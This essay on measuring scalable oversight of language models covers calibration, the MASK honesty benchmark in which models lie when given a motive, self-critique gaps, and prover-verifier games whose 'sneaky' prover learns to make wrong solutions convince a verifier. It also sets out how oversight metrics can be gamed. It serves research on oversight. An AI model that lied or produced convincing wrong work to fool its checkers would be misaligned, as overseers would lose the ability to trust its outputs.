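The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement term. The calibration error is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The refinement term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, whatever confidence the model states. A model that is always 100% confident and gets 90% of its answers right scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. One that is always 60% confident and gets 60% right scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The first model has the better (lower) score because it is more accurate, even though the second is perfectly calibrated.

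The Brier score is still a fair way to compare calibration methods on one model. If the first model learned to state 90% confidence while giving the same answers, its score would improve from 0.10 to 0.09 entirely because of better calibration. Judge accuracy is likewise a fair way to compare oversight methods on the same models, but differences in judge accuracy between models also reflect capability.

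Without the refinement term, however, the metric no longer measures how well a model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer can have zero calibration error if 60% of them are correct, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which ones are wrong. An overseer that did this would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't identify any errors.

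### Honesty and accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model states with what it believes. They ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms. Consistent answers count as its belief. They then give the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example by assigning it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, whether or not the belief is true. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie.

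Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Unlike TruthfulQA, the benchmark therefore does not reward a model for knowing more.

But part of the negative correlation comes from capability. A model that has no consistent belief about a fact cannot lie about it, and small models often have none. For example, Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, so Llama has the higher honesty score. Yet Llama was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases, compared with 47.6% for Claude. In the remaining cases, the models evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

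The same thing happens within the Qwen2.5 family. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of examples with a lie rose from 15% to 49%. Among examples where the model was clearly honest or clearly lying, the share of lies rose from 49% to 68%. Larger Qwen models did lie more, but the honesty score exaggerates the trend. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that the honesty score's negative correlation with compute weakened when they left out examples where a model had no belief. On a stricter version of the score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, leaving out these examples removed the correlation.

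Comparing a model with itself is still a good idea, and the score responded to attempts to improve honesty. Telling Llama 2 7B to be honest raised its score by 12.2 points without changing the model. But a model that evaded every question would also score 100%, so reports should give the score alongside the share of explicitly honest answers. An oversight metric has a similar flaw, because an overseer that rejects every answer catches every error.

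### What a model can detect but not explain

The most useful comparison for oversight may be between the flaws a model can detect and those it can explain to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each model to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques. Because the same model did all three tasks, a difference between its abilities cannot come from one model knowing more than another.

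They put the three abilities on one scale. The model writes two answers and something has to choose between them:

- Generation: choose at random.
- Detection: choose the answer that the model rates less likely to be flawed.
- Critique: have the model criticise both answers, and choose the one with the less serious flaw in the judgement of a person.

The score is how often the chosen answer beats another answer from the same model. Random choice wins 50% of the time, and a perfect choice between two answers wins at most 75%. If detection scored 62% and critique 57%, the 5-point gap would reflect information about the model's flaws that its critiques did not convey. An overseer needs that information, so narrowing the gap would improve oversight even if the model's answers stayed the same.

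Detection beat critique on the main task, which was summarising what a passage said about a topic. The gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Detection also beat critique on logic puzzles, but did worse than critique on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conclude that larger models may still have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques.

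The measurement can err in either direction. A model might detect a weak summary because its style suggests a careless writer, which leaves the model no specific flaw to explain. But the model also has an advantage when writing critiques, because it can guess at flaws and a person checks each critique.

A gap can also change with capability, even though both scores belong to the same model. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures the gap between generating answers and verifying them. This gap was zero or negative for small models with nearly every verification method, and a relative version of it grew with pretraining compute. A gap between detection and explanation is also zero for a model that does neither. Researchers therefore need to report the detection score as well as the gap, and they still need to test how the gap changes with scale.

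Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people. Their labellers found flaws in 54% of a model's summaries alone, and in 78% when they could read the model's critiques. To check whether the labellers were accepting bad criticism, the researchers used summaries that people had written to contain a particular hidden flaw. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers of the summaries judged about the same share of the labellers' criticisms valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it. This is close to the metric that oversight needs, because it counts known errors that people would otherwise have missed and checks for false alarms. Both conditions used the same kind of summaries, so a better answering model can't explain the gain.

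Later work on critics has kept some of these distinctions. *Critique-RL* (2025) separately measures how well a critic tells right answers from wrong ones and how much the answering model improves. When a 7-billion-parameter critic advised a 72-billion-parameter model, the answers still improved, but by less than with smaller answering models. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tracks how often criticism leads a model to replace a correct solution with a wrong one. This is useful because a critic that corrects many errors and introduces many can produce the same final accuracy as one that does little of either.

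*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) directly tests whether error detection depends on capability. It uses a second model's disagreement to flag wrong answers, and correlates detection with the capability gap between the two models. The correlation was 0.12 on MMLU, 0.63 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and −0.22 on grade-school maths. The MMLU result is encouraging, since pairs of equal size from different families did best there, but its p-value implies only about 12 pairs of models. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to 0.65, so detection on MMLU could depend on the gap as much as it does on TriviaQA.

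### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Training for accuracy alone can make a model harder to oversee. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

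Their alternative was a game between a large prover and a small verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong ones that do.
3. A fresh verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

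By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at about 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

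The most accurate model was thus the hardest to check, which is good evidence that checkability is not just another measure of capability. The human evidence is less complete for deceptive solutions. In a pilot study, people's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws.

They also tested the verifier without giving it credit for a better prover. They gave it equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem and recorded how often the solution it rated highest was correct, so guessing scores 50% however good the prover is. The verifier still improved from round to round. However, this method excludes problems that the prover almost always or almost never solves, so the set of problems may differ between provers.

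Kim and Lee found that an existing definition of checkability partly measures capability. One of Kirchner and colleagues' requirements is that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accepts a solution if it is correct. Suppose a prover solves 60% of problems and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions. The first requirement then holds on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of problems. If a better prover solves 80%, the figure rises to 72%, although the verifier still accepts 90% of correct solutions. Kim and Lee's definition gives 90% in both cases because it leaves out the prover's accuracy, much as calibration error leaves out the refinement term.

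In their version of the game, one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The rewriter must keep the original answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. The rewriter kept the answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy after rewriting was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, whereas their version of the original game reached 22.3%.

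This design holds accuracy fixed, so only the presentation can make the solution easier to check. Kim and Lee showed that the loss of accuracy disappeared, but they did not test whether the rewritten solutions were still easier for people to check. They also suggest that the original game may have done badly in their experiment because its prover could not reason before writing a solution.

In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a weaker model takes over from a strong one at random points in a solution, and the strong model earns reward only if the weaker one can carry on successfully. Earlier work on chess had found that being a good partner in this sense differs from being a strong player. But the team's success rate would also rise with a better weak model, so it would need the same controls as judge accuracy.

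### A capability check built into the experiment

The experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026 included a capability check in its scoring rules. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. On each benchmark, they measured the share of the remaining headroom that a method closed:

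headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, so the metric, like adjusted recovery, gives no credit for what the model could already do. The score for each failure is the geometric mean across its benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The share of headroom closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. These methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had not seen.

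Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's score on MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school maths) or IFEval (following precise instructions). They also left out benchmarks where the untrained model scored below 0.05, because such a low score might reflect missing ability rather than an alignment failure.

The check against capability loss was lenient. A method failed only if its 95% interval on one of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. All ten reported methods passed, even though their IFEval scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability stayed the same.

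Requiring two confidence intervals not to overlap makes a drop harder to detect than testing the difference directly. With 200 prompts and accuracy near 70%, the intervals separate only after a drop of about 13 points, while a 95% interval for the difference would exclude zero after a drop of about 9 points. Several of the IFEval drops would probably have been significant if the difference had been tested directly.

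For safetywashing, the more important omission is that the check doesn't reject capability gains. MMLU scores were the same or higher for eight of the ten methods. A method that taught the model more facts might reduce hallucination, pass the check and look like an alignment method. Capability gains probably don't explain most of these results, because the agents had only about 30 minutes of training per method and could not use a stronger model's outputs as training data.

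A stricter rule would limit the change in both directions, for example by requiring its 95% interval to lie within five points of zero. With accuracy near 70%, this would take about 650 questions for each model on each test even if the true change were zero, or fewer if both models answered the same questions. Any overseer or overseen model that an oversight method trains would have to pass. The tests should also include the oversight task itself, with each model working alone.

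Chen and colleagues chose alignment failures with public benchmarks partly so they could judge by an objective score whether a method worked. They excluded scalable oversight, citing it as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise. Their design is a useful example of how to control for capability, but it doesn't include an oversight score.

### When judge accuracy rises and oversight disappears

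Suppose three models answer questions alone, and then a judge answers the same questions with each model's help under some protocol. The scores are invented.

| | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Judge using the protocol | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Gain from the protocol | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Gain as a share of the model's errors | 6.7% | 5% | 0% |

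Judge accuracy rises from 72% to 90% as capability increases (rank correlation 1), while the protocol's gain falls (rank correlation −1). A developer who reported only judge accuracy could describe this as an 18-point improvement in oversight, even though the protocol had stopped helping. The gain also shrinks as a share of the errors left to fix, so the strongest model having fewer of those errors doesn't fully explain the fall.

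Even the gain can be the same for very different overseers, because it is only the number of errors a judge corrects minus the number of right answers it replaces with wrong ones. On 1,000 questions, the weakest model makes 300 errors, and the judge gets 20 more answers right than the model. The judge might have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 120 and introduced 100.

### The baseline can create its own correlation

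The falling gain in the table is real because the scores are exact. In an experiment, noise can produce the same negative correlation between unaided accuracy and gain, even if the protocol helps every model equally. A model that scores too high by chance on the unaided test looks more capable than it is, and its gain looks smaller because the unaided score is subtracted from the aided one. A model that scores too low by chance looks less capable and seems to gain more.

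Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the models' true unaided accuracies, σ_e that of the noise in measuring them, and σ_u that of the noise in measuring judge accuracy. If the true gain is the same for all models and the two kinds of noise are independent, the expected correlation is about

−σ_e² / √[(σ_b² + σ_e²)(σ_u² + σ_e²)]

With 100 questions and accuracy near 80%, each score has a standard error of 4 points. If the models' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is −16 / √(32 × 32) = −0.5. With a standard deviation of 8 points, about the same as in the table, it is still −0.32. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this that a protocol stops working on better models.

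Measuring unaided accuracy on two separate samples of questions keeps the luck that affects a model's capability rank from also affecting its gain. The first sample ranks the models by capability. The second provides the baseline to subtract from the judge's accuracy, and the judge should answer the same questions because this makes the gain more precise. A capability score from unrelated benchmarks can replace the first sample, but researchers who want to control for ability on the task itself need both samples.

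### A specification for the metric

A better metric would measure what share of the errors that the overseer misses without help it catches under the protocol. Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Working alone, the overseer rejects 80 of the wrong answers and accepts the other 120. Under the protocol, it catches 48 of those 120, or 40%. With or without the protocol, its threshold for rejecting an answer is set so that it rejects 5% of the right answers.

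An overseer that looks again without help will also catch some errors it missed the first time, so the protocol accounts for only part of the 40%. If an unaided second look of the same length catches 18 of the 120 errors, or 15%, the protocol adds 25 percentage points.

This figure need not change when the model improves. If the model makes only 100 errors and the overseer alone still misses 60% of them, the protocol would catch 24 of those 60 at the same 40% rate. If it also still catches every error the overseer found alone, it would catch 64% of all errors, as before. The overseer's share of correct verdicts would rise from 88.8% to 91.9%, but only because there would be more right answers to accept.

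The full specification has five parts, and people could game each of them.

Researchers should keep the pair of models fixed when they compare protocols. They could still choose a pair that favours their method, since the gain from debate varied widely between pairs in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, so they should name several pairs in advance. A protocol that includes training could also make the overseen model more capable, even if the pair is nominally unchanged, so researchers should test the trained model under the rival protocols too.

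The results should include a baseline in which the overseer accepts every answer the model gives. This baseline catches no errors, but it shows how accurate the answers are without oversight. Agent score difference removes the benefit of that accuracy by assigning the model an answer to defend. A poor prompt can weaken the baseline, as can allowing the model one attempt while the protocol uses many. Saunders and colleagues found that using critiques to improve answers might not be competitive once they controlled for computation, so the baseline and the protocol should have the same computing budget.

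The main score should count only errors that the overseer could not find alone. An experimenter could inflate this score by giving the unaided overseer too little time or information, or by planting errors that the protocol is good at catching. The overseer's unaided second look should therefore have the same time limit and source material as the protocol. The test should also include both natural and deliberate errors, since a protocol that catches honest mistakes may miss deception. The study by Saunders and colleagues included both kinds.

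Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, because an overseer could otherwise raise its score by rejecting more answers. Kirchner and colleagues measure how often a verifier accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones, and Zhang and colleagues bound the two kinds of error separately for a fallible human checker. An experimenter could still choose the rejection threshold after seeing the test results, or include right answers so obvious that nobody would reject them. Researchers should choose the threshold on other data and report the resulting false-alarm rate on the test. They should also include right answers that look suspicious.

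Finally, the test should cover several levels of capability and vary the overseer and the overseen model separately, which a comparison of slopes also requires. The easiest way to game the test is to drop the levels where the method fails or report only an average. The test also needs more questions as models become more capable, because they make fewer errors. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 errors per 1,000 questions, so finding 120 that the overseer misses would take at least 6,000 questions.

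The levels should extend far enough to show where a protocol stops working. In Kirchner and colleagues' maths experiment, training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, training produced accurate solutions that were hard to check. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but a test with only one verifier size would not have revealed either failure.
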